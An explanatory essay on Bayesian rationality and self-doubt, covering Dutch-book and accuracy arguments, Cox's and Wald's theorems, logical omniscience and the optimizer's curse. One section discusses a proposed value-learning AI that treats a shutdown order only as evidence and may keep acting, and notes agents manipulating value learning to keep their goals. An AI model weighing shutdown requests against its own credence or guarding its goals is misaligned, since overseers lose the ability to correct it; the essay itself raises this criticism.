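# Must a rational agent be Bayesian about its own fallibility, and is it dogmatic if it is not?

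## What does the claim say?

Bayesianism is the view that a rational agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them on new evidence by Bayes' rule. An agent, in this literature, is anything that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants, such as a person, a firm, or perhaps a computer program. The usual examples concern beliefs about the outside world, such as tomorrow's weather or the cause of a disease. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a rational agent must also have probabilities about its own errors, including errors in how it works out which option is best and even in what it is trying to achieve, and that an agent without them is dogmatic. "Bayesian self-uncertainty" is a short name for this requirement.

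### One decision and three kinds of doubt

A doctor has to choose between an operation and a drug for a patient with a tumour in his arm. She does not know whether the tumour is type A or type B. The operation works very well against type A but badly against type B, while the drug works moderately well against both. She scores the outcomes by how much she wants them: 90 for operating on type A, 20 for operating on type B, and 60 for using the drug on either. Decision theorists call such a scoring a utility function.

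Her credence (her degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1) that the tumour is of type A is 0.4. To compare the treatments, she calculates the expected utility of each, which is the average of its possible scores, weighted by her credence that she will get each one. The operation's expected utility is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48, and the drug's is 60, so she should prescribe the drug. *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on making decisions this way, gives the example of a traveller who sees a 1% chance of using a $10 insurance policy that would refund a $500 air fare. The policy is worth $5 to him on average, so he should not buy it.

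Now a test comes back positive. The test gives a positive result for 90% of type A tumours and for 20% of type B tumours. By Bayes' theorem the doctor's credence in type A, given the positive result, is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

The doctor's prior was 0.4 and her posterior is 0.75. Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem, which is arithmetic, but conditionalization needs an argument. This is the rule that after learning E, an agent's new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E. If the doctor follows the rule, the expected utility of the operation rises to 72.5 and she should operate.

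So far she has doubted only a fact about the world, but she may also have misjudged the utility of operating, which she estimated at 72.5. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that her estimates for operations run 20 points too high, and 0.5 that they are accurate. She then takes off 10 points and still operates, since 62.5 is more than the drug's 60. Next she looks up her old cases and finds a run of disappointing operations, which is three times as likely if she overestimates as if she does not. Conditionalization raises her credence in the bias to 0.75, so the correction grows to 15 points and her estimate for the operation falls to 57.5. She should now prescribe the drug, though she has learned nothing new about the tumour.

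A flaw in the doctor's reckoning is in a sense just one more fact about the world, but the ideal theory has no obvious place for it. According to *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the principle of maximizing expected utility does not require an agent to calculate anything. The options have their expected utilities whether or not anybody works them out, and working them out takes time. An agent at a fork in the road generally does better to take the better road at once than to compute first which one is better. But a real agent can often find these expected utilities only through some procedure, and the procedure can go wrong even when the agent has its facts right.

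There is also the possibility that the doctor's scores are the wrong scores. She has been counting years of life, and the patient is a violinist who might give up some years to keep the full use of his hand, which the operation endangers. On a utility function that puts the hand first, suppose the operation scores 40 for type A and 10 for type B, and the drug scores 70. If she now sets her doubts about her own bias aside and gives a credence of 0.8 to the first utility function and 0.2 to the second, the operation still wins, by 64.5 to 62. If a conversation with the patient brings the 0.8 down to 0.6, the drug wins by 64 to 56.5. (Averaging in this way assumes that the two utility functions share a scale, which is not a small assumption.)

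In the textbook model, an agent has a credence function and a utility function, and the rule for change over time applies only to the credences. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed extending it to the utility function. According to *Value Learning* on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, he would give an artificial agent a probability distribution over a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single function fixed in advance. A value learner is an agent whose goal is to satisfy preferences that it does not yet fully know and must learn from evidence. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, addresses the problem that people care about far more than their actions can show, so a learner has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He proposes Bayesian models that infer a person's values from their other values as well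 as from their behaviour. For example, a doctor who knows that her patient loves the violin can guess how he would feel about a numb hand without having seen him make a choice about it.

The doctor's question about the patient has an answer, and the patient can help her find it. But if the doctor were choosing for herself, she might not know how much she minds a numb hand, which is a question about what her utility function is. She might also ask whether she ought to mind it more than she does, and in that case it is far from clear what she would be assigning a credence of 0.6 to.

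### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the case for Bayesian self-uncertainty runs as follows.

1. Rational beliefs are Bayesian. They are credences that obey the laws of probability, and the agent revises them by conditionalization.
2. An agent's own estimates and goals are among the things it can be wrong about.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will come to treat their estimates and goals as open to error in this way, whatever they started with.
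4. An agent that does not treat them so is dogmatic: it holds beliefs in such a way that evidence which ought to change them cannot.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to establish a norm. Suppose every rational belief is Bayesian, and "my estimates run high" and "my goal is mistaken" can be true or false beliefs. Then a rational agent that considers either one has a credence in it and updates that credence like any other.

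Some economists treat premise 1 almost as a definition. According to *Rationality of Belief*, a decision maker counts as rational under uncertainty in modern economic thought if she satisfies the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954 and behaves as if she had a prior. The paper concedes that this notion is hardly intuitive even for economic theorists. Anyone who does not accept the definition will want a reason to believe premise 1, so we need to ask whether the standard arguments show that rational beliefs must be Bayesian.

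Premise 2 combines a claim about utility estimates with a claim about final goals, and the two need separate treatment. A utility estimate can be wrong about the utility that the option would in fact bring. There is no such obvious thing for a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, to be wrong about. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) adds that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns new ones, and the old values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. The doctor has no stake in the tumour being type A, but she may well have a stake in keeping her current values. Three questions therefore bear on premise 2: whether an agent must doubt its own estimates of how good its options are, whether it can be uncertain about its own utility function and what would change if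 it were, and whether never questioning a final goal is a mistake in reasoning.

Premise 3 moves the argument from what agents ought to do to what they will do. It is the conclusion of a convergence argument, which is meant to show that capable agents end up with Bayesian uncertainty about themselves from any starting point. The prediction could be true even if premise 1 is false, since agents might adopt the habit because it is useful. It could also be false while premises 1 and 2 are true, if capable agents turn out to be irrational in just this respect. We can test it by asking whether capable agents would come to reason about themselves in this way, and whether current AI systems track their own uncertainty as a Bayesian would.

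*Rationality of Belief* describes a case that is awkward for premise 4. A graduate student assigns probability 1 to his being among the best economists in the world, then fails his preliminary exams and applies Bayes' rule to the news. Because he gave the alternative probability zero, and any number times zero is zero, his credence stays at 1. He has followed the updating rule exactly and is still completely dogmatic. So we can ask of premise 4 both whether a Bayesian agent can be dogmatic and whether an agent can correct itself without being Bayesian.

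### Dearnaley's argument from scientific competence

Roger Dearnaley, a contributor to LessWrong, defends a narrower thesis and starts from a more practical case, an AI that matches skilled humans at most tasks, including research in science and engineering. He argues that to do research at all, such a system must consider several conflicting hypotheses, be unsure which is right, and shift its confidence among them by something close to Bayes' rule, since the exact calculation would take unlimited computing power. Its priors will be informed guesses, which matter less once it has a few good pieces of evidence. It must also think up new hypotheses and find experiments that are worth their risk. Because it does not yet know which hypothesis is true, it has to estimate that risk under every plausible one.

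Much of his case rests on the limits of models. Nobody can compute the behaviour of an ecosystem from particle physics, so scientists use many models, each of which holds within some range of conditions. A competent researcher notices when a question falls outside a model's range and becomes more careful.

The claim also extends to values. Before a value learner acts, it has to predict both what will happen and whether people will be happy with it. For the second prediction it uses a model of human preferences, which is also fallible and reliable only within a certain range. Many researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, worry that such a model will give bad answers in unfamiliar situations. Dearnaley regards this as an instance of a general problem that the builders of any scientifically competent AI have to solve anyway, and he infers that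 an AI that still had the defect would be too poor a scientist to threaten human survival. His *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024) describes the resulting design, which reasons in an approximately Bayesian way over hypotheses about both the world and the correct utility function. In his *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* (2024), the agent also allows for error in its utility estimates, subtracting a margin from each one when it has many uncertain options to choose from.

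Science is less closely tied to Bayes than Dearnaley sometimes suggests. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* he gives "the scientific method" as another name for approximate Bayesian reasoning. But Bayes' rule only redistributes confidence among hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. It doesn't generate new hypotheses or design experiments, and Dearnaley himself lists these as further abilities that a research AI needs. Human scientists also do good work without writing down a prior. It would be more defensible to say that a competent researcher treats the hypotheses it considers roughly as a Bayesian would. That is probably enough for his purpose, but it doesn't support premise 1 as a law for all rational belief.

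Dearnaley uses the same picture to explain how people could correct such an AI. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people change it or shut it down. In his account, people cannot directly edit the AI's credences about utility functions. Whatever they tell it, even "Please shut down!", is evidence about what they want, and the AI should adjust its credences exactly as far as that evidence warrants.

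Suppose the doctor is 0.95 confident that her patient, on reflection, wants the treatment, and in the middle of a painful week he tells her to stop. Perhaps 30% of patients who want a treatment on reflection say this at some point, as do 90% of those who do not want it. Her posterior that he wants it is (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.86. She has taken his request into account, but if she goes by her credence alone, she continues the treatment.

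Dearnaley counts this as a merit, since an AI with better evidence than its critics can tell them so. He acknowledges that it also makes correction depend on the quality of the AI's reasoning. The AI must be a working Bayesian with reasonably good priors about human values and must never assign a prior of 0 or 1, and he would have it demonstrate all this in a secure test environment before release. One reader objected that corrigibility is a matter of alignment, not a degree of rationality. The objection has some force, because a shutdown order that works only when the AI finds it persuasive gives people much less control than an off switch.

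### Where the stronger claim goes further

Dearnaley's argument covers only value learners that are capable of science. He excludes capable AIs with fixed utility functions written by humans because he expects them to cause disaster, which implies that they could exist. He also accepts the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any level of intelligence can pursue any goal. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024) he argues only that competent designers will be selective about which agents they build. He has a wider view that a partly aligned value learner has a "basin of attraction" within which it would move the rest of the way to human values, and that releasing anything else would probably be fatal, but he calls this an opinion and not a mathematical proof.

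The claim about every rational agent drops the restriction to value learners, which matters because what a value learner's utility function ought to be is a question about what people want. That is a question of fact, like the type of the tumour, so scientific skill extends to it. An agent whose final goal is to produce as much steel as possible needs rival hypotheses about ores and furnaces, and it should doubt its forecasts of output. But nothing in metallurgy requires it to consider the hypothesis that steel is not worth producing. If it studied human psychology, it might learn in great detail that people want other things, but knowing what we want is different from wanting it, as a commenter on *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* wrote in reply to Dearnaley.

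Dearnaley offers a partial answer. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* he imagines an agent without the value-learning design that realizes fallible engineers built its planning process. The agent can't use this process to decide whether to replace it, because the process will always favor itself, and the proposed replacement has the same problem. Dearnaley believes a clever enough agent would see this and treat the two processes as rival hypotheses, using approximate Bayesian reasoning to judge which is closer to the one its makers would have wanted had they been more capable. But this standard depends on the makers' wishes, and Dearnaley lists caring about those wishes among the conditions the agent must already meet. The steel producer could follow the argument, agree that its planning process has flaws, and still compare the two processes by how much steel each would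 yield.

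## Do the standard arguments show that rational beliefs must be Bayesian?

Premise 1 combines probabilism, a norm for credences at one time, with conditionalization, a norm for changing them. Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability: no credence is below 0, every truth of logic gets credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), conditionalization is indispensable to virtually all scientific applications of Bayesian decision theory, but a rule can be useful to scientists without binding every rational agent. The arguments that these norms do bind every rational agent start from bets, accuracy, assumptions about what plausibility is like, or a comparison of decision procedures.

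### Two tickets on the weather

Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. Suppose also that she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true for a price in dollars equal to her credence in it. A bookmaker can then sell her a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain for $0.60 each. Exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for $0.80, and she would have to pay him $1.

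Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded this way of thinking about probability, saw that anyone whose credences break the probability laws is vulnerable to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's betting odds obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. The argument needs this converse theorem, since obeying the laws would have little point if it left the agent just as exposed to a guaranteed loss.

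An obvious objection is that the farmer can decline to bet. No bookmaker knows her credences or can make her trade on them, and if one did turn up, he might foolishly buy both tickets from her for $1.20 and give her a sure gain. Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. He repairs the argument by letting agents accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then take the foolish bookmaker's offer too, so incoherence would bring no special advantage. But even a certain loss of money would look like a practical misfortune and would not obviously make her beliefs defective as beliefs.

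Ramsey answered that the loss only reveals an inconsistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the farmer values them at $1.20 because they come separately. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, thinks this wrongly places the fault in how the farmer values bets rather than in the farmer's beliefs. He imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them is more confident that P than that P or Q, something is wrong with its beliefs, even though it doesn't value bets at all. He suggests that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, whether or not the agent would bet at them. If reasoning alone can show that a set of odds guarantees a loss, then something is wrong with the beliefs that sanction those odds. He doesn't claim that this argument is a conclusive proof.

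Which bets a credence sanctions as fair depends on what else the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might stake $2 on either of two bets, but he would not take both and risk having to walk home, so two bets can each be fair without the pair being fair. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents" who value only money and value each dollar equally. Even then, the fault lies in their credences and preferences together, so it is hard to conclude that the same credences would be defective in an agent with different preferences.

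Brian Hedden has raised a subtler difficulty about the prices. The ticket on rain costs the farmer $0.60, so she stands to gain $0.40 if it rains and lose $0.60 if it does not. If she weights these amounts by her credences in rain and in no rain, both 0.6, she gets 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60, or −$0.12, and turns the ticket down. The usual argument concludes that she accepts the ticket by assuming that her credence in no rain is 1 minus her credence in rain, which is one of the laws the argument is supposed to establish.

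The argument still has some force for agents that act on their beliefs. If an agent sets a price on every uncertain prospect and adds up the prices, it will contradict itself unless those prices follow the probability laws. This gives a norm for agents that already evaluate their options with a single number for each proposition.

### A ticket bought and sold back

Suppose the farmer corrects her credences. She now has a credence of 0.5 that her barometer will fall overnight, and 0.8 that it will rain if the barometer falls. But she plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in rain if she sees the barometer fall. David Lewis devised a betting strategy against plans like this, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973.

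That evening she pays $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, refundable if the barometer does not fall. She also bets $0.10 at even odds that it will fall. Both bets are fair given her credences. If the barometer falls, she wins $0.10 on the side bet, but her credence in rain is now 0.6, so she sells the ticket back for $0.60 and loses $0.20 on it. If the barometer does not fall, she gets her $0.80 back and loses the side bet. She loses $0.10 overall in both cases. If she had planned to go above 0.8, the bookmaker would have bought the ticket from her first and sold it back at the higher price, with her side bet still on the barometer falling. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from such strategies.

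The bookmaker has to know that evening what she will do in the morning. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that if she has no plan, and just finds herself with a credence of 0.6 after seeing the barometer, nobody could have known which bets to offer her. The argument is therefore a reason not to adopt a rule that conflicts with conditionalization, but it gives no reason to think that an agent must have a rule at all.

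David Christensen made a more general objection in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991). A bookmaker can make a sure profit from any two people who disagree, and nobody infers that one of them is irrational. Bradley (2024) gives an example in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*. One person has a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be cloudy and pays £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it is not. Another has a credence of 0.9 and pays £9 for a ticket that returns £11 if it is. Together they lose £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it is not. One person would lose the same amounts if she bought the first ticket on Sunday with a credence of 0.5 and the second on Monday with a credence of 0.9, even if she had only looked at a weather forecast in between. So a guaranteed loss from bets made at two different times does not by itself show that a person is irrational.

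Defenders reply that Lewis's argument instead targets a conflict between the credences and the plan that the farmer has at the same moment. In the 1996 paper, Christensen answers that an updating rule is not a belief. He might be disposed to become confident that a friend would succeed in giving up smoking on hearing that the friend was trying, though he would not now accept a bet at long odds on it. Such a disposition may be bad, but it is not a present belief about the friend's chances, and deductive logic has no rules about belief change on which to model a criticism of it.

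Bradley gives a different defense of the idea that losses over time can be a sign of irrationality. He counts a loss against an agent only if the agent knows at each stage about all the bets and still takes them. Someone who expects to learn passes this test, because if she could tell from the offers on Sunday that her better-informed self would be more confident of clouds, she would become more confident at once and refuse the first bet. A forgetful agent also passes, by deferring to its earlier self. An agent fails only when neither self defers to the other. This is a plausible account of consistency over time, but it doesn't show that conditionalization is the only acceptable way to change one's mind, since the forgetful agent has not conditionalized.

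Lewis's argument also assumes that the propositions an agent might learn form a partition, a list of which exactly one is true. Dmitri Gallow shows that when the possible pieces of evidence overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even an agent that conditionalizes. Suppose a card is equally likely to be a 1, a 2 or a 3, and a colleague will look at it and announce either that it is not a 3 or that it is not a 1. Before the announcement, the agent's credence that the card is a 2 is 1/3. Conditionalizing on either announcement raises it to 1/2. The bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket that pays $1 if the card is a 2 from the agent for $0.33 beforehand and sell it back for $0.50 afterwards.

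The agent should have conditionalized on the fact that its colleague *said* "not a 3". If he chooses at random between the two announcements when the card is a 2, hearing either one leaves the agent's credence that it is a 2 at 1/3. His possible announcements form a partition, but the agent needs to know what they are and recognize which one it has heard. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for experiences that make nothing certain. Suppose the doctor with the tumour patient has a smudged report and is only 0.8 confident that the result is positive. A positive result would put her credence in type A at 0.75, and a negative one would put it at about 0.08. Jeffrey's rule weights these by 0.8 and 0.2, giving about 0.62. But the rule also requires a partition, and Gallow's objection applies to it too.

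### Distance from the truth

Some philosophers prefer arguments that don't involve money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes arguments that evaluate credences by their purely epistemic value, usually their accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the agent's credences and the propositions' truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A lower score means greater accuracy.

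The farmer's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain had an inaccuracy score of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, whether or not it rained. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. She could have been closer to the truth whatever the weather, and she could have worked this out without any evidence about rain. James Joyce proved in 1998 that, for a range of accuracy measures, any credences that break the probability laws are dominated, meaning that some other credences are more accurate in every possible case.

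This argument depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the plain differences without squaring them, credences of *a* in rain and *b* in no rain score (1 − *a*) + *b* if it rains and *a* + (1 − *b*) if it doesn't. These two scores add up to 2 for every pair of credences, so no pair can do better than another in both cases, and the argument no longer rules out the farmer's 0.6 and 0.6. Defenders of the argument can reject this measure because it rewards unjustified certainty. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − *x*) + 0.3*x* for holding credence *x*, which is smallest when *x* is 1, so she would expect to become more accurate by becoming certain for no reason. On the Brier score, the expected penalty is smallest at 0.7. Measures on which a probabilistic agent always expects its own credences to do best are called strictly proper, and according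 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* they are now the usual choice. Requiring such a measure is sensible, but it may not persuade a critic who doubts that credences should be probabilities in the first place.

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the approach to updating. They proved that an agent who compares plans for responding to evidence will expect conditionalization to yield the most accurate credences. The farmer thinks rain 0.8 likely if the barometer falls. Given that estimate, a later credence of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20 (counting only the proposition that it will rain), while a later credence of 0.8 has one of 0.16. This shows why a plan to adopt 0.6 looks bad to her, but not that it will turn out badly, since she is relying on her own forecast.

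R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later removed that dependence by proving a dominance result for an agent's prior and plan together. If the plan departs from conditionalizing, some other prior and plan have a better combined score however things turn out. The table shows the sum of the farmer's Brier scores before and after she looks at the barometer, for her original prior and plan and for one rival pair that beats them. Her prior for the three outcomes, in the order of the rows, is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The rival prior is 0.34, 0.17 and 0.49, and the rival plan is to conditionalize, which gives a credence of 2/3 in rain if the barometer falls.

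| What happens | Farmer (plans to hold 0.6) | Rival (plans to hold 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | 0.940 | 0.927 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | 1.940 | 1.933 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0.420 | 0.405 |

The margins are small but all in the same direction. Because the rival starts from a different prior, the farmer cannot tell from the table whether to blame her plan or the credences she began with.

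All these proofs assume that the truth does not depend on which credences the agent adopts. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes a case where it does. A yoga teacher who is always right tells a student that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. If her prior credence in success, given this information, was 0.5, she conditionalizes by adopting 0.5. But a credence of *n* has an expected Brier penalty on that one proposition of *n*(1 − *n*), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If she wanted only accuracy, she should make herself certain that she will succeed or certain that she will fail.

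Carr uses a second handstand example to present an argument by Michael Caie, whose own favorite examples are beliefs that refer to themselves. In this example, the student succeeds if their credence in success is 0.5 or less, and fails otherwise. The most accurate credences are then 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which do not add up to 1. Caie concludes from such cases that rational agents should sometimes break the probability laws. Carr would keep the laws and conditionalization, though she points out that the familiar proofs of both work only if we ignore the effect that adopting a credence has on the world. To keep them, she gives up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy, which was what made the approach attractive. Cases like these may be rare for beliefs about the weather, but an agent's beliefs about itself are a natural place to find them, since a surgeon's confidence that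 her hand will be steady, for example, may well help to steady it.

### The theorems of Cox and Wald

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox published a derivation of the probability laws that doesn't rely on bets or accuracy. He assumed that the plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and how plausible A is given B, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that different ways of working out the same plausibility agree. With some further mathematical conditions, these assumptions imply that the numbers can be rescaled into probabilities. Cox left some of those conditions unstated, and Joseph Halpern later constructed a counterexample to the looser version of the theorem.

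Cox's argument depends mostly on the assumption that a single number can represent how plausible a proposition is. Someone who thinks that limited evidence justifies only a range of credences will not accept this assumption. Cox's rules also relate the plausibility of A given B to other plausibilities, but a separate argument is needed to show that an agent who learns B must adopt that value as its new credence in A.

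The statistician Abraham Wald compared whole procedures for turning data into decisions. His complete class theorem, from the 1940s, is about admissible procedures. A procedure is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. In the simplest setting, with a finite number of states and the option of choosing between procedures at random, every admissible procedure maximizes expected utility for some prior. The doctor's problem is small enough to check, because she has only four ways of using her test. The table gives the average score of each, using the same scores and test results as before.

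| Procedure | Score if type A | Score if type B | Best if credence in A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always operate | 90 | 20 | above 0.91 |
| Operate only if positive | 87 | 52 | between 0.23 and 0.91 |
| Always use the drug | 60 | 60 | below 0.23 |
| Operate only if negative | 63 | 28 | never |

Operating only after a negative result is worse than operating only after a positive one, whichever tumour the patient has, so no prior makes it the best choice. Each of the other policies is best for some range of priors.

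This may be the most useful result of the group for building an agent, because it concerns performance and does not assume that the agent has credences. For the same reason, it cannot show that the agent needs them. A nurse could perfectly follow the written rule "operate if the test is positive" without ever having thought about how common type A tumours are. The theorem also assumes a complete list of states, known scores for the outcomes, and known odds of each test result in each state, so its guarantee does not cover a doctor who has never heard of type C tumours.

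### Doubting one's own arithmetic

A student multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408. She knows that she gets about one such sum in ten wrong, so she gives a credence of 0.9 to the product being 408. That seems right for someone who takes her own fallibility seriously, but if the probability laws require certainty about every necessary truth, her credence ought to be 1, because 17 × 24 is 408. A bookmaker who can multiply will buy a ticket from her for $0.90 that is certain to pay $1. The accuracy argument also counts against her credence, since a credence of 1 would be more accurate in every possible world.

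This is the problem of logical omniscience, and it is especially awkward for the case for Bayesian self-uncertainty. The doctor was supposed to have credences about errors in her own calculations. She can coherently think that she often makes mistakes, because that is an ordinary fact about her. But read strictly, the laws that are meant to require this self-doubt also require her to be certain of every truth of arithmetic. She would then already know whether any given calculation was right, and could not doubt it.

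One response is that the laws describe an ideal reasoner and the rest of us should get as close as we can. But getting closer in one respect can make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when an agent must bet on a claim it knows to be either logically true or logically false, odds of 0 or 1 might save it from a sure loss, though an intermediate credence would better reflect its evidence. The student would satisfy the laws for this one proposition if she declared herself certain of 408, but she would have no better reason to believe it than before.

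Pettigrew suggests counting only losses that occur in every world that is possible as far as the agent can tell. The student has not ruled out that the product is 398, so by this standard the bookmaker's profit does not show that she is irrational. This standard seems better, but it limits what the argument can establish. The argument now supports only the requirement that an agent be coherent over the possibilities it has not ruled out. It does not cover how a limited reasoner should rule possibilities out, which methods such as logical induction are designed to address.

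### Credences about oneself

The betting argument has sometimes been used against self-doubt. Van Fraassen's principle of Reflection requires an agent to trust its future opinions. Its present credence in a claim, given that its later credence in that claim will be *r*, should also be *r*. He showed that a bookmaker can set up a sure loss for anyone who violates the principle, using much the same strategy as Lewis. Christensen replied with the example of a woman who has just taken a drug that she knows will convince her within the hour that she can fly. She would be foolish to be confident that she can fly now just because she expects to be confident later. If a guaranteed loss over time were always a sign of irrationality, she would be irrational for having an accurate opinion of the drug.

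Anyone who relies on Lewis's argument therefore needs a reason to accept it and reject van Fraassen's. According to *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, an agent is incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved, just as an inconsistent set of sentences cannot all be true under any interpretation. By that test, the argument for the probability laws succeeds and the argument for Reflection fails, but the paper leaves open whether a sound argument of this kind exists for conditionalization.

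Suppose that some version of all these arguments works. A rational doctor who has a credence that her estimates run high should then have a matching credence that they do not, and she should plan to revise both by conditionalization when she looks up her old cases. This much applies to beliefs about herself as it does to beliefs about tumours. But if she has never formed an opinion about her estimates, there is no ticket on her errors that she would buy at the wrong price and no credence in them to score. Cox's theorem would give her one only because it assumes at the outset that every proposition has a plausibility. Savage's axioms have a similar effect, since they assume that she can rank any two options, including bets on her own mistakes. (Whether an agent that cannot rank all its options is open to money pumps, series of trades that leave it worse off, is a separate question.)

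Somebody who avoids incoherence by having no opinion in the face of plain evidence is hardly more rational than somebody who tries to take the evidence into account and makes a mistake. But her error is ignoring evidence, and we would need a norm about evidence to criticize her for it. Meacham doubts that the pursuit of accuracy can justify all the norms that Bayesians want, including those about evidence.

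The arguments also don't settle how much doubt she should start with, since they apply to any prior that obeys the probability laws. With a prior of 0.5 that she overestimates operations, her old cases were enough to make her prescribe the drug. She would have been just as coherent with a prior of 0.01, but the same cases would have raised it to only about 0.03. She would then have taken less than a point off her estimate of 72.5 and operated.

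## Must an agent doubt its own estimates of how good its options are?

The doctor with the tumour patient needed her old cases to find out that she overestimates how good operations are. But anyone who picks the best-looking of several options has reason to expect it to turn out worse than they estimated, even before checking any records and even if their estimates are right on average.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

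Suppose a hospital can fund one of three new treatments, each with a true value of 0 on the hospital's scale. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many cases. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. If the hospital picked a treatment at random, its estimate would be right on average. But it picks the treatment with the highest estimate, which is on average 0.85 above the true value. Smith and Winkler named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and called this gap the expected disappointment.

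The gap narrows when one option is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of 1, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from the 0.22 originally produced by a faulty simulation. Increasing the spacing to 3 raises the success rate to 98% and reduces the expected disappointment to 0.07.

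Now suppose the hospital has ten treatments whose true values vary too. The true values and the errors each follow a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is a true value plus an independent error, so the estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal averages 1.54, so the winning estimate averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Because true values and errors vary equally, each accounts for half of the winning estimate on average, so the winning treatment's true value averages about 1.1.

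The hospital has still chosen well, because a random treatment would be worth 0 on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The problem is the forecast, which can be far off for a planner who makes many such choices and adds up the expected results. If each choice is between two equally good options and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the planner's total will be too high by about 0.56 per choice. Making more choices doesn't cancel out the errors, because most of the chosen options are overestimated.

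Companies that test changes to their websites tend to overestimate the effects of the winning changes when they use the same experiments to select them and to measure their effects. Mudd et al. (2025) note that this bias is larger when the experiments are noisier or the selection threshold is higher, and smaller when the true effect is larger.

### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior over the true values and to rank the options by their posterior means. Suppose the hospital's prior for a treatment's true value *x* is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and its estimate *v* is *x* plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density of *x* is proportional to

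exp(−*x*²/2τ²) × exp(−(*v* − *x*)²/2σ²).

This is largest where *x*/τ² = (*v* − *x*)/σ², and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *v* × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The posterior is also a bell curve, so its peak is its mean. The hospital should therefore multiply each estimate by the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and error variances. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the prior mean is not 0, the same factor applies to the estimate's distance from the prior mean. With ten treatments and both variances equal to 1, the factor is one half, and the winning estimate of 2.2 shrinks to 1.1, which is what the treatment is worth on average.

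The formula doesn't include the number of treatments. If the treatments are independent, then once the hospital knows a treatment's own estimate, it learns nothing more about that treatment's true value from finding out whether it beat nine others or 999. The correction to the winner is still larger when there are more treatments, because the winning estimate tends to be higher. With a thousand treatments, the winning estimate would average about 4.6, and the hospital would subtract 2.3 instead of 1.1.

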